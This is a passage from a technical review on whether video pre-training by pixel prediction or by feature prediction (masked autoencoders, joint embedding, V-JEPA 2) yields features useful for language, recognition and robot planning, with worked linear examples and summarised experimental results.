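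Patel relayed a Google DeepMind researcher's explanation that little can transfer between text and images or video because a network represents text by its meaning but receives images and video only as compressed pixels. If that were the main obstacle, SigLIP 2's more meaningful codes should have helped language more than raw pixels did. Tong and colleagues found similar perplexities with every encoder they tried, and raw pixels did marginally better than the rest.

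The missing benefit counts against the idea that video fills important gaps in what language models know, but it doesn't refute it. Few words in an average text depend on physical knowledge such as how a glass falls, so improving that knowledge might hardly change perplexity. The slow frame rate also removed much of what distinguishes video from still images. A glass dropped from one metre hits the floor after 0.45 seconds, so at one frame per second, one frame may show it in the hand and the next may show it in pieces.

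Video was more useful for predicting how a scene changes. In this test, the network received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicted the next view. A planner then used the predictions to choose a route. The baseline network had trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Replacing half of this with text, captioned images or video improved the planned routes. Uncaptioned video improved them most, so some of what the network learned from general footage apparently transferred to the robot's camera.

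Tong and colleagues also report that navigation data needs to make up only 1% of the training mixture, with little gain from adding more. This is promising for the premise that reuse requires little new data, but 1% of their 200 billion tokens is still 2 billion, or up to about 8 million frames. The rest of the mixture included videos for which another model had written descriptions of the actions, so the result can't be attributed entirely to uncaptioned video.

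Their results suggest a second reason why text prediction gave broad abilities first: visual prediction may need more data before it becomes useful. As the computing budget $C$ grew, the best amount of language data grew in proportion to $C^{0.53}$ and the best amount of visual data to $C^{0.63}$. If these trends continued, the ideal ratio of visual to language data would be 51 times higher for a network of a trillion parameters than for one of a billion. However, the team measured visual loss on still images, not video, and the networks they trained had far fewer than a trillion parameters.

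### Other tests of transfer

Still images gave a cleaner null result. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks on identical text, including picture captions, but gave one network in each pair blank placeholders instead of the pictures. Because both networks read the same captions, caption style could not explain any difference between them. Across six network sizes, the loss on ordinary text differed by 0.006% on average, and scores on 15 language tests were also close.

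The pictures did help the largest network with some spatial problems posed entirely in words, such as tracking where objects are or planning a route. They improved physical common sense less consistently. Since the networks only predicted text, the experiment tests the value of seeing pictures, not of predicting them. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch did best, by a small margin, without images in its pre-training data.

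Hwang and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B, an already trained language model, and trained it on about 7 million uncaptioned YouTube clips to predict the features of the next patch of each frame. They then trained it to answer questions about images and compared it with a copy that had not been trained on the video. The video-trained model scored 2.9 points higher on video tests and 5.1 points higher on image tests.

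It also averaged 48.9 on text tests, compared with 48.0 for the copy and 51.4 for the original language model. The 0.9-point lead over the copy is weak evidence of a benefit, because two rounds of image training from the same starting model gave results 11.7 points apart on one reasoning test.

The gains on images and video may have little to do with motion. The clips had one frame every five seconds, and nearly all the improvement came in the first 30% of training. Scores rose by 8.2 points on questions about charts but by only 1.5 on a test of fine timing. Hwang and colleagues say they would have to shuffle the frames to find out whether the model had learned from the order of the frames or just from seeing more pictures.

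Other tasks can favour video. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared CogVideoX1.5-5B, a video generator, with Qwen3-4B, a language model of similar size. They froze both models and trained small add-on modules for each task. The video generator received each puzzle grid as a picture and had to produce a clip ending in the solution, while the language model received the grid as text and answered in text.

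On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the generator solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. The generator also did better on four of five games. The exception was finding checkmate in one move, which the team attributes to the amount of chess writing in the language model's training data. On some route-finding tasks, the generator needed as few as a tenth of the examples the language model did.

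That exception is what one would expect from Levine's argument, but the other results show that video pre-training can also prepare a model for abstract problems. They don't show how much of the video model's advantage came from pre-training, because the format may also have helped. A picture of a grid makes it obvious which squares are neighbours, while a string of text does not. If both models had answered in text, the comparison would have favoured the language model.

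### Watching with a goal

Levine still sees a use for video in training robots. In the interview with Patel, he imagines someone who watches recordings of sports for a year and only then learns that their job is to play tennis. They would have got much more out of the recordings if they had known this from the start. A robot also has a job, and Levine expects its goal to focus its perception, just as people concentrating on a task can miss things right in front of them. He adds that including web data in robot training already helps robots generalise.

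This defense of the method also changes it. The usual plan is to train on video first and choose a task later. By then, a goal can only help the robot select from what the network has already learned. To guide the learning itself, the goal has to be present during video training, for instance if the network trains on robot tasks and video together. The video loss would still reward predicting the tablecloth, but the robot's task would separately reward learning about the cup.

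Watching without a purpose still has some value in the tennis example. After a year of watching sports, the viewer would know how a ball bounces and what a serve looks like, and would probably learn faster than someone who had never seen the game. General video also helped more than extra footage of the task itself in the navigation experiment by Tong and colleagues. Levine doesn't regard a goal as a complete solution. Researchers could test how much a goal helps by giving two networks the same video and robot data, training one on the video first and the other on both together.

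## Whether predicting pixels yields useful features

Researchers test whether a network has learned useful features by freezing it and training a small second model, called a probe, to predict properties such as an object's category or position from the network's activations. For years, networks trained to reproduce images did worse on these tests than networks trained to match features, at least at identifying objects. A theory based on very simple networks explains much of the gap. Newer pixel-trained networks have narrowed the gap and now lead on some tasks that depend on geometry.

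### A background that crowds out an object

An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Take one with just two inputs, the brightness of the background $b$, which has a variance of 100 across images, and the position of an object $p$, which has a variance of 1. Both vary independently around zero. The network has one hidden unit, so it can pass on only one number, $h = b\cos\theta + p\sin\theta$. It reconstructs the background as $h\cos\theta$ and the object as $h\sin\theta$, and training chooses the angle $\theta$. The expected squared error is

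$$101 - (100\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 1 + 99\sin^2\theta$$

The error is lowest at $\theta=0$, where $h$ is the background's brightness and contains no information about the object. The network still reproduces 99% of the variance. If it kept the object's position instead, its error would be 100 times as high.

A second hidden unit would solve the problem, since the network could then keep both numbers. Measuring the object's position in centimetres instead of metres would also make the network keep it, because the position's variance would rise to 10,000, but the position would be no more useful than before. In a real image, an object's size and contrast affect what the network keeps in the same way as the choice of unit does here.

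Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance in data. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that linear autoencoders of any size perform PCA.

### Recognition and pixel variance

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, examined how far real images have this problem. They combined two tasks in one loss:

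$$\|W^\top V^\top X - Y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|Z^\top V^\top X - X\|^2$$

Here $X$ contains the images and $Y$ their labels. The encoder $V$ produces $K$ features, from which $W$ predicts the labels and $Z$ reconstructs the images. At $\lambda=0$ the encoder is trained only to predict the labels, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches PCA. The two tasks are perfectly aligned if the same encoder is best for every $\lambda$. Balestriero and LeCun proved that this requires the $K$ main patterns of similarity among the images (the top eigenvectors of $X^\top X$) to span the same space as the $K$ main patterns among the labels (those of $Y^\top Y$).

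No dataset they examined met this condition, so they also measured partial alignment. For images without backgrounds, the tasks aligned well even when $K$ was only 20% of the number of pixel values. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, alignment rose only in proportion to $K$. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all made alignment worse.

They then trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImageNet. A classifier that received only the directions with the most variance, which together account for 90% of it, reached 45% accuracy. One that received only the directions with the least variance, which together account for 20%, reached 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly.) Variance falls off steeply in natural images, so the second set contains many more directions, which makes its higher accuracy less surprising. Guessing among 200 categories would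 give 0.5% accuracy, so the high-variance directions still carry substantial information, despite the paper's title.

The order of learning may matter more than the final result. Autoencoders learned the directions of greatest pixel variance first and the rest exponentially more slowly, so the features useful for recognition kept improving long after the reconstructions looked good. Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs in ten categories, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A low pixel loss therefore doesn't guarantee good features. But the more accurate network reconstructed images just as well, so a network with enough capacity can have both good features and a low pixel loss.

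### Masking and Gaussian noise

The masked autoencoder, which Meta researchers introduced in 2021, makes reconstruction harder by dividing an image into patches, hiding about 75% of them and passing only the rest to an encoder. A smaller decoder then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches. After training, engineers keep only the encoder. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raises the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, from about 50% to 74%.

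They proved that masking can bring reconstruction closer to recognition in a linear network, while adding Gaussian noise to the input cannot. The two-input example shows why noise fails. If noise of variance $a$ is added to a feature of variance $v$, the best linear reconstruction recovers $v^2/(v+a)$ units of the feature's variance. With $a=10$, the network can recover about 91 units from the background and 0.09 from the object. Adding equal noise to every feature never changes which one has the most recoverable variance, so the hidden unit still keeps the background.

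Masking can change which features a network learns first, because the network can fill in a hidden pixel only from other pixels that vary with it. Suppose one isolated pixel in an image flickers with a variance of 100, while an object makes 64 other pixels brighten and darken together, each with a variance of 1. Without masking, a single hidden unit encodes the flickering pixel, since its variance is greater than the object's total of 64. If masking hides each pixel with a probability of 75%, the flickering pixel is visible only a quarter of the time, so the unit can recover a variance of just 25 from it. About 16 object pixels remain visible, and the network can fill in the others from them, so the unit encodes the object instead and recovers a variance of about 61.

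However, the pixels of a wall also vary together, and a wall usually covers more of the picture than a cup. Masking favours features that can be predicted from the visible patches, whether or not they are useful. Balestriero and LeCun found that masking helped with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but that any mask larger than one pixel made alignment worse on images of Arabic digits.

The proof covers linear networks, so it doesn't show that current video generators learn poor features, even though they train by removing Gaussian noise. A generator's best estimate of the clean video is generally not a linear function of its input, as the rolling-ball example showed.

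### Strong and weak irrelevant features

The main alternative to reconstruction for still images is joint embedding. It trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, while a constraint prevents it from producing the same features for every image. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derived exact solutions for linear versions of both methods.

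If the alterations add variance $a$ to a feature of variance $v$, reconstruction ranks features by $v^2/(v+a)$, as before. Joint embedding ranks them by $v/(v+a)$, the share of variance that comes from the image itself, so a feature's overall size no longer gives it an advantage.

Suppose the alterations double the variance of the object's position from 1 to 2, which gives it a score of one half under either method. The network has room for only one feature, so to learn the position rather than the background, it needs alterations that bring the background's score below one half. If the background's variance is 100, joint embedding needs alterations that add more than that variance, while reconstruction needs them to add more than 199 times as much. If the background's variance is 0.01, reconstruction leaves out the background even when the alterations don't change it, but joint embedding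 still needs them to more than double the background's variance.

Van Assel and colleagues proved that joint embedding needs weaker assumptions about the alterations than reconstruction does when irrelevant features are strong, and that reconstruction is preferable when those features are weak. They expect irrelevant features to be strong in most real data. They also proved that more data cannot make up for badly chosen alterations in either method, although it can when the training data have labels. This counts against the hope that scale alone will produce good features, but the proof assumes a network with just enough capacity for the important features.

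Joint embedding also depends on engineers knowing which changes to an image don't matter for the task. A network that learns to ignore shifts of a photograph may discard information about an object's position that a robot needs to grip it.

Van Assel and colleagues tested deep networks on ImageNet images corrupted by pixelation, noise or blur. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder's accuracy fell by 25.1% on average, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. This agrees with the theory, although pixelation and blur mainly remove information, so they are an imperfect substitute for a strong irrelevant feature.

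In video, a later frame can replace the altered image. *VJEPA* (2026) likens predicting future features to canonical correlation analysis, which finds whatever in the past correlates best with the future, even if its variance is small. Random flicker doesn't correlate from past to future, so feature prediction can ignore it. But a static background, like the tablecloth's pattern, correlates perfectly. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) examined networks that learn to tell a sequence's real future from the futures of other sequences. When the noise changed slowly, the networks organised their features around it, and probes could not recover the variables that described the motion.

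### What linear theory cannot settle

Balestriero and LeCun showed that their linear analysis also describes a flexible nonlinear encoder at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. Modern decoders are deep and nonlinear, so the analysis doesn't determine what an encoder trained with one eventually learns.

Conde Mendes and colleagues constructed artificial data with two hidden factors that depend on each other but are uncorrelated, as when an object appears on the right whenever the background is either very bright or very dark. PCA and linear autoencoders find only the factor with extra variance. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit can find both, depending on its activation function. But its reconstruction error is higher than the linear network's, so choosing the network with the lower loss would mean choosing the worse features.

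This would not help the network learn the object in the two-input example, where the background and the object are independent. In real scenes, a shadow, a hand and a cup depend on one another, but nobody knows how much a large network gains from this, and the usual tests may not reveal the gain. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* warns that features which suit classification can be poor for forecasting and planning, and that reconstruction can improve how useful variables are encoded when the network's design suits the data.

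### A stronger masked autoencoder

The best evidence for pixels comes from Pixio, a masked autoencoder that Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. The team, at Meta and the University of Hong Kong, suspected that the original design was holding the method back and made four changes:

- **A deeper decoder.** In an original encoder of 32 layers, the best features appeared around layer 20, probably because the later layers were helping to reconstruct pixels. Deepening the decoder from 8 to 32 layers moved this work out of the encoder. Accuracy on ImageNet, judged by each picture's nearest neighbours, rose from 35.3% to 55.8%.
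- **Larger masks.** A network can fill in a single missing patch by copying its surroundings, so Pixio hides blocks of 4 × 4 patches. Blocks of 8 × 8 made the missing content too unpredictable and gave poor results.
- **More summary tokens.** Pixio has eight slots for information about the whole image, where the original had one.
- **More varied data.** The team used 2 billion web images and sampled those that were hard to reconstruct more often.

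On the same web images, the three design changes raised the score from 37.9% to 59.5%, so the data alone were not enough.

The team compared Pixio with DINOv3, a leading method that trains on features. Both networks they tested were distilled from much larger ones. Pixio had 631 million parameters and DINOv3 had 841 million.

| Test | Original masked autoencoder | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
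| Error in estimating indoor depth (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Accuracy of camera position and direction, indoor scenes | 65.6 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Labelling every pixel by category (ADE20K) | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Robot learning, average of four benchmarks | not tested | 75.3 | 78.4 |

Pixio did worse than DINOv3 at classifying ImageNet images with a linear probe, although DINOv3's training data had included those images. Pixio also did slightly worse on one test of depth estimation in driving scenes. R3M, a much smaller network made for robotics, averaged 77.2 on the four robot benchmarks and beat Pixio on two of them.

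These results are compatible with the theory. Estimating depth requires information about surfaces and edges across the whole image, much of which isn't needed to name the main object. An agent that has to grasp objects needs this geometry, so ImageNet accuracy understates the value of pixel-trained features for robots. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels, because the two methods also used different data and designs.

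### The cost of predicting one pixel at a time

Chen, Radford and colleagues had earlier copied language modelling more literally. In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (2020), they trained Image GPT, a transformer that predicts an image's pixels in sequence and has no built-in knowledge of two dimensions. A linear probe on its features classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than a well-known network trained with labels. OpenAI's *Image GPT* post reported that models which generated better images had more useful features. But a picture of only 128 by 128 pixels requires 16,384 predictions, and most researchers turned to patches and compressed codes.

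In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how much computing pixel prediction would need at scale. For a given computing budget, they trained networks of different sizes, using less data for the larger ones, and looked for the best combination. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, the best ratio was more than 400 pixels of training data per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text. They attribute the difference to how little meaning a single pixel carries.

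The best combination of network size and data also depended on the goal. According to the fitted trends, the best use of a thousand times more computation for classification is a network about 48 times larger, trained on 21 times more data. For completing half-hidden images, it is a network about 30 times larger, trained on 34 times more data. The trend for the pixel loss itself was close to the one for classification, which is some evidence against the idea that lowering a pixel loss mainly improves picture quality, at least at this tiny resolution. Going from 32 to 64 pixels a side improved the completed images considerably but classification only slightly.

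Yan and colleagues tested their trends with a run of $3.5\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, predicting 46.39% accuracy on ImageNet and obtaining 46.41%. Extending the trend to $10^{24}$ operations gives 84.9% for a network of 81 billion parameters trained on half a billion images of 64 by 64 pixels. A standard masked autoencoder gets comparable results with $4.6\times10^{20}$ operations, about 2,000 times fewer, and DINO needs fewer still. The team concludes that the bottleneck is computing power, not data, and expects the method to become feasible within five years. That forecast relies on extending the trend almost 3,000-fold beyond the largest run. It is also weak evidence about how much computing video generators need, because they work on compressed codes.

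### From still images to the next frame

Predicting the next frame differs from reconstructing a still image because the network already has the previous frame. If the background in the two-input example stays the same between frames while the object moves, a network that can copy the last frame can use its hidden unit for the object's motion instead of the background.

But copying the last frame also makes the task too easy. If the object's position changes between frames with a variance of 0.1, copying reproduces 99.9% of the variance and leaves little error to drive further learning. Copying is harder when the camera moves, because near and far surfaces shift by different amounts.

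In *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate each next frame of a video, then tested its features with probes on ImageNet and on Something-Something V2, a set of clips of human actions in 174 categories. With complete earlier frames as input, the network scored 31.0% on ImageNet and 14.7% on Something-Something V2, compared with 75.0% and 58.7% when parts of those frames were masked. A video generator that continues from complete frames may therefore produce good pictures without learning equally good features.

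The choice of target made less difference. In short training runs of their full method, Li and colleagues got 73.5% and 62.4% when the network generated pixels, and 73.2% and 62.5% when it generated SigLIP 2 features. Latent codes from an image compressor did slightly better than either, but codes from a video compressor gave only 54.8% on the action clips. The full method also includes a loss on learned features, which may have reduced the differences. After longer training, their largest network reached 81.4% and 69.5%, below the 84.6% and 75.3% of V-JEPA 2, which predicts the features of masked video.

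Training on video seems to matter more for recovering a robot's actions than whether the training target is pixels or features. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, froze a range of networks and trained probes to infer a robot arm's movement from the features of successive frames. They scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder trained on video pixels, scored 0.46, and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.40. Two autoencoders trained to reconstruct still images scored −0.55 and −0.36, even though they preserved pixels most accurately. Web-DINO, trained on the features of still images, scored −0.01. The networks also differed in data and design, so these scores can't isolate the effect of training on video.

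In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical encoders on the same video of a simulated two-legged walker. One learned to reconstruct pixels and the other to predict the features of masked regions. Probes recovered the walker's physical state, including its velocities, with an $R^2$ of 0.78 from the pixel-trained encoder and 0.47 from the feature-trained one. For the walker's actions, the figures were 0.44 and 0.23. The scene contains little besides the walker, and Van Assel and colleagues' theory favours reconstruction in such cases.

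The feature-trained encoder did better over longer periods. Kosova and Croce trained a model on each encoder's features to predict what came next, then let it continue from its own predictions for 47 steps. Compared with receiving the true features at every step, this made the model's error on average 8.0 times as large with the pixel-trained encoder and 6.5 times as large with the feature-trained one. Adding noise to the images also disturbed the feature-trained encoder less. The experiment used small networks and a single environment, but it suggests that the features that record the current state most fully are not always the easiest to predict from.

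## Predicting features instead of pixels

In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts features instead of pixels. Because the features are learned, training can lower the loss by making them less informative as well as by predicting them better.

### How a JEPA learns

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, applies the design to video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a training step with four parts:

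1. The software hides large blocks of a clip, and an encoder $E$ converts the visible patches into features.
2. A target encoder $\bar E$ receives the complete clip and converts it into features as well.
3. A predictor $P$ receives the features of the visible patches and the positions $m$ of the hidden ones, and estimates the features at those positions.
4. The loss compares these estimates with the target encoder's features.

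If $x$ is the visible part of the clip and $y$ the whole clip, the loss is

$$L=\|P(E(x),m)-\bar E(y)\|_1$$

where the bars mean the sum of absolute differences over the hidden patches. Say one hidden block contains a ball rolling past patterned wallpaper. A pixel loss penalises every error in the pattern, while this loss does so only if the target features describe the pattern.

### Collapse and how to prevent it

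Training can fail in a way researchers call collapse, where both encoders give the same constant features for every clip. The predictor then gets zero loss by outputting that constant, even though the features contain no information.

A case with a single feature shows how training gets there. A ball is at position $p$ and moves to $p+e$, where $e$ is an unpredictable nudge. The encoder outputs $sp$, the target encoder outputs $\bar s(p+e)$, and the predictor multiplies its input by $w$. With squared error, which is simpler here than absolute error, the expected loss is

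$$(ws-\bar s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)+\bar s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

If one encoder does both jobs, $\bar s=s$ and every term contains $s^2$. Halving $s$ then cuts the loss to a quarter, so training shrinks the feature towards zero, where it no longer encodes the ball's position.

V-JEPA 2 avoids this by making the target encoder a slow-moving copy of the encoder, which the loss never adjusts directly. Each training step instead replaces the copy's weights $\bar\theta$ with $\alpha\bar\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta$, where $\theta$ are the encoder's weights, as *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes for the first V-JEPA. With $\alpha=0.999$, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the encoder at each step. In the ball example, training can now directly change $s$ and $w$ but not $\bar s$, so shrinking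 the encoder's feature no longer reduces the error from the nudge. The loss is lowest at $ws=\bar s$, and the feature can keep its size. However, constant features would still give zero loss, so the method removes the pull towards collapse but doesn't make collapse impossible.

Frozen targets are safer. They come from an already trained encoder that stays fixed, such as DINOv2, which Meta trained on still images. The targets still vary from clip to clip, so predicting a constant gives a large loss. The drawback is that they contain only the information the older encoder kept.

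A third remedy adds a penalty for uninformative features. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and predictor together with two loss terms, one for prediction and one that pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution. According to *Sub-JEPA* (2026), the second term projects the features onto random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. If they do in every direction, the features as a whole are Gaussian. Constant features produce a single spike in every direction, so they fail every test. LeWorldModel has one loss setting to tune, while the only earlier method that trained everything together had six.

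### Predictable features and useful features

Preventing collapse doesn't determine which information the features keep. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) tested LeWorldModel's method on a simulated task in which an agent pushes one ball to a target while avoiding a second ball. The features varied widely from frame to frame, so they had not collapsed. Distances between them correlated with changes in the second ball's position (0.40), but not with changes in the controlled ball's position (−0.0008). A planner that measures progress by such distances can't detect when the controlled ball has reached the target.

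One explanation, proposed in *Predictive Closure* (2026), is that training favours features that leave little uncertainty about their own next values. Encoding a fixed background therefore adds nothing to the loss, while encoding one that changes at random adds all of its entropy. This would explain a 2022 finding by Sobal and colleagues that a JEPA represented a moving object better when the background changed at random than when it stayed fixed. The paper also cites a model of the video game Pong that encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. In another experiment, a randomly changing visual cue determined which action would earn a reward, and a probe could barely recover the cue from the features.

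One remedy is to train the network to infer the action from the features before and after it. The network can't do this if the features are constant or omit the controlled ball. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) names two methods that rely on this training alone to prevent collapse. The training requires recorded actions, though, which ordinary video lacks.

Predicting features doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty. V-JEPA 2's predictor outputs a single prediction, so when a ball may roll left or right, either the prediction is a compromise between the two or the features leave out the direction. Leaving out the direction keeps the loss low but makes the features of little use to a robot that has to catch the ball. Wu and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2.1, the 2026 successor, predicts features for navigation with a diffusion model, the same remedy that worked for pixels.

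### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues trained encoders of up to a billion parameters on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of footage. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from the DROID robot dataset. The predictor takes the current frame's features, the gripper's state and an action, and predicts the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later.

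The paper calls the robot video unlabelled because the team used no record of the task or of whether the robot succeeded. But the team did use the gripper's position, direction and opening in every frame, and calculated the actions from them. The result is good evidence that a network can reuse what it learns from video to control a robot after training on a small amount of robot data, but not that it can learn control from video alone.

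To give the robot a task, a user supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into features $z_g$. The planner looks for actions $a$ that minimise

$$\|W(a;s,z)-z_g\|_1$$

where $W$ is the new predictor, $s$ the gripper's state and $z$ the current features. It samples 800 candidate actions, keeps those with the best predicted results, samples again around them, and does this ten times. The robot then makes one movement of at most about 13 cm, takes a new picture, and plans again.

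The team used Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in DROID. On average across both labs, the robot picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of attempts with the cup and 25% with the box. In one lab, the team also tested two alternatives: Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, and Cosmos, an early version of NVIDIA's video generator. The team fine-tuned Octo on all of DROID and adapted Cosmos to predict the results of robot actions.

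| Task (10 attempts each) | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 10% | 0% |

The speeds differed even more. On the same graphics card, V-JEPA 2 evaluated 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, or one every 2 milliseconds. Cosmos evaluated 800 in four minutes, or one every 300 milliseconds, so a complete pick-and-place attempt took over an hour. The comparison is strong evidence that planning with features takes less compute, but weaker evidence that the features contain better physics, because Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from and its planner measured progress in a latent code built for reconstruction. Distance in such a code probably gives the background more weight than the cup.

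V-JEPA 2 also relied on manual setup. For pick-and-place, the team supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the planner switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The team also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

### Surprise at impossible events

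Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them an ordinary event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes, and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido and colleagues adapted this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model received the first frames of a clip and predicted the features of the next ones. The team measured surprise as the distance between these predictions and the features the target encoder computed from the actual frames. They counted the clip with the higher surprise in each pair as the model's choice of the impossible event.

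V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes, and in 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder trained on video pixels, was tested in the same way, with prediction error as the measure of surprise. Two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were asked which clip was impossible. All three did only marginally better than untrained networks.

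Accuracy varies widely between kinds of events, which the averages don't show. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA reached 98% accuracy on whether an object has support, but did not do significantly better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects pass through each other. These failures matter for robots, which depend heavily on contact. The team suggests that collisions may be too rare in the training video, or that the frame rate is too low to follow them.

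V-JEPA needed little data for this ability. A version trained on 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on every property in this experiment, and one with 115 million parameters scored above 85% on IntPhys. Changing how the software hid parts of the clip changed the score by only about 5 points. The team concludes that the ability comes from predicting in feature space.

This result is good evidence that predicting features can teach a network that objects persist, but poor evidence that predicting pixels can't. VideoMAEv2 differed from V-JEPA in its training data and in how it hid patches, as well as in its target. The measure of surprise may also disadvantage pixel models. A missing ball changes a small part of the picture, and errors in predicting the texture of the rest can outweigh that change even if the model's activations reflect the ball's absence.

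### Predicting the next frame's features

*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction: Towards Unified and Scalable Visual World Modeling* (Yao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) controls these factors much better. It introduces VANE, whose encoder learns by predicting the features of each frame from the frames before it. The targets come from a frozen DINOv2. A small decoder also generates the frame's pixels from the predicted features, so VANE isn't a pure feature predictor.

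At a billion parameters, VANE scored 45.5 on anticipating what a cook will do one second later, while V-JEPA 2.1 scored 38.4. The two models had different training data, so the team also trained networks of 300 million parameters on the same images and videos for 50,000 steps. They then scored these networks with probes on ImageNet, on the action clips of Something-Something V2, and on labelling every pixel in ADE20K.

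| Method | Target | ImageNet | Actions | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VANE | Frozen DINOv2 features | 84.5 | 72.3 | 45.1 |
| VANE | Latent code (VA-VAE) | 81.8 | 68.0 | 37.1 |
| VANE | Slow-moving copy | 81.0 | 67.5 | 35.3 |
| VANE | Pixels | 75.8 | 56.1 | 24.1 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Frozen DINOv2 features | 82.7 | 70.6 | 41.5 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Slow-moving copy | 81.8 | 72.0 | 38.4 |

Predicting the next frame worked better than filling in masked patches when the targets came from DINOv2, but worse when they came from a slow-moving copy of the model. The advantage of next-frame prediction therefore depends on a good fixed target. Part of the advantage also comes from predicting pixels, since without the extra decoder VANE's score on ADE20K falls to 42.8, only 1.3 points ahead of V-JEPA 2.1 with the same targets.

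Raw pixels were by far the worst target, whereas in the 2025 next-frame study by Li, Jin and colleagues, pixels and features did about equally well, perhaps because that method included a loss on learned features even when predicting pixels. But VA-VAE's latent code, which a decoder can turn back into a picture as in a video generator, beat the slow-moving copy on all three tests. That code was aligned with the features of a pretrained encoder, so it combines learned features with the ability to be decoded. The content of the target therefore matters more than whether it can be decoded.

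A network that predicts DINOv2 features also gains knowledge from DINOv2's training on 142 million images, which a network predicting pixels doesn't get. But VANE learned something its targets lack. Its billion-parameter version scored 75.9 on the action clips, while a larger DINOv2 than the one that supplied the targets scored 50.7. DINOv2 was trained on still images, which can't teach a network which way an action unfolds.

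### Matched comparisons in control

Probe scores don't show whether a robot can use the features to act. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) froze four video encoders of similar size and trained an identical small predictor on each to forecast the effects of a simulated robot arm's actions. A planner then used each predictor to open a drawer and close a door.

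The planner succeeded in 98% of attempts with features from V-JEPA 2.1, 97% with V-JEPA 2, 35% with VideoMAEv2 and 32% with VideoPrism, a Google encoder trained partly to match videos with captions. When the team added noise, snow or missing patches to the camera images, the average success rate fell to 46% with V-JEPA 2.1 and to under 1% with VideoMAEv2. On opening a window, a task absent from the predictor's training, the planner succeeded in 88% of attempts with V-JEPA 2.1 and 0% with VideoMAEv2.

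The team tested whether the planner needed a trained predictor. Using V-JEPA 2's features and a predictor with random weights, the planner closed the door in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 with the trained predictor. A robot can therefore close a door just by moving towards frames that look more like the goal. The drawer task did require a trained predictor, since the planner never succeeded with the random one.

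The reason for V-JEPA's advantage is less clear. Its features don't seem to have been easier to predict, since over five steps the predictor added 6.3 mm of error to the object's estimated position with V-JEPA 2 and 10.5 mm with V-JEPA 2.1, compared with 6.5 mm with VideoMAEv2. V-JEPA's features did locate the object more accurately before prediction, to within about 8 mm instead of 16 mm. The encoders also differed in training data, clip length and resolution, with 576 patches per frame for V-JEPA 2.1 and 196 for VideoMAEv2. The planner followed intermediate images from an expert's demonstration, so the planning scores overstate what it could do with a single goal image.

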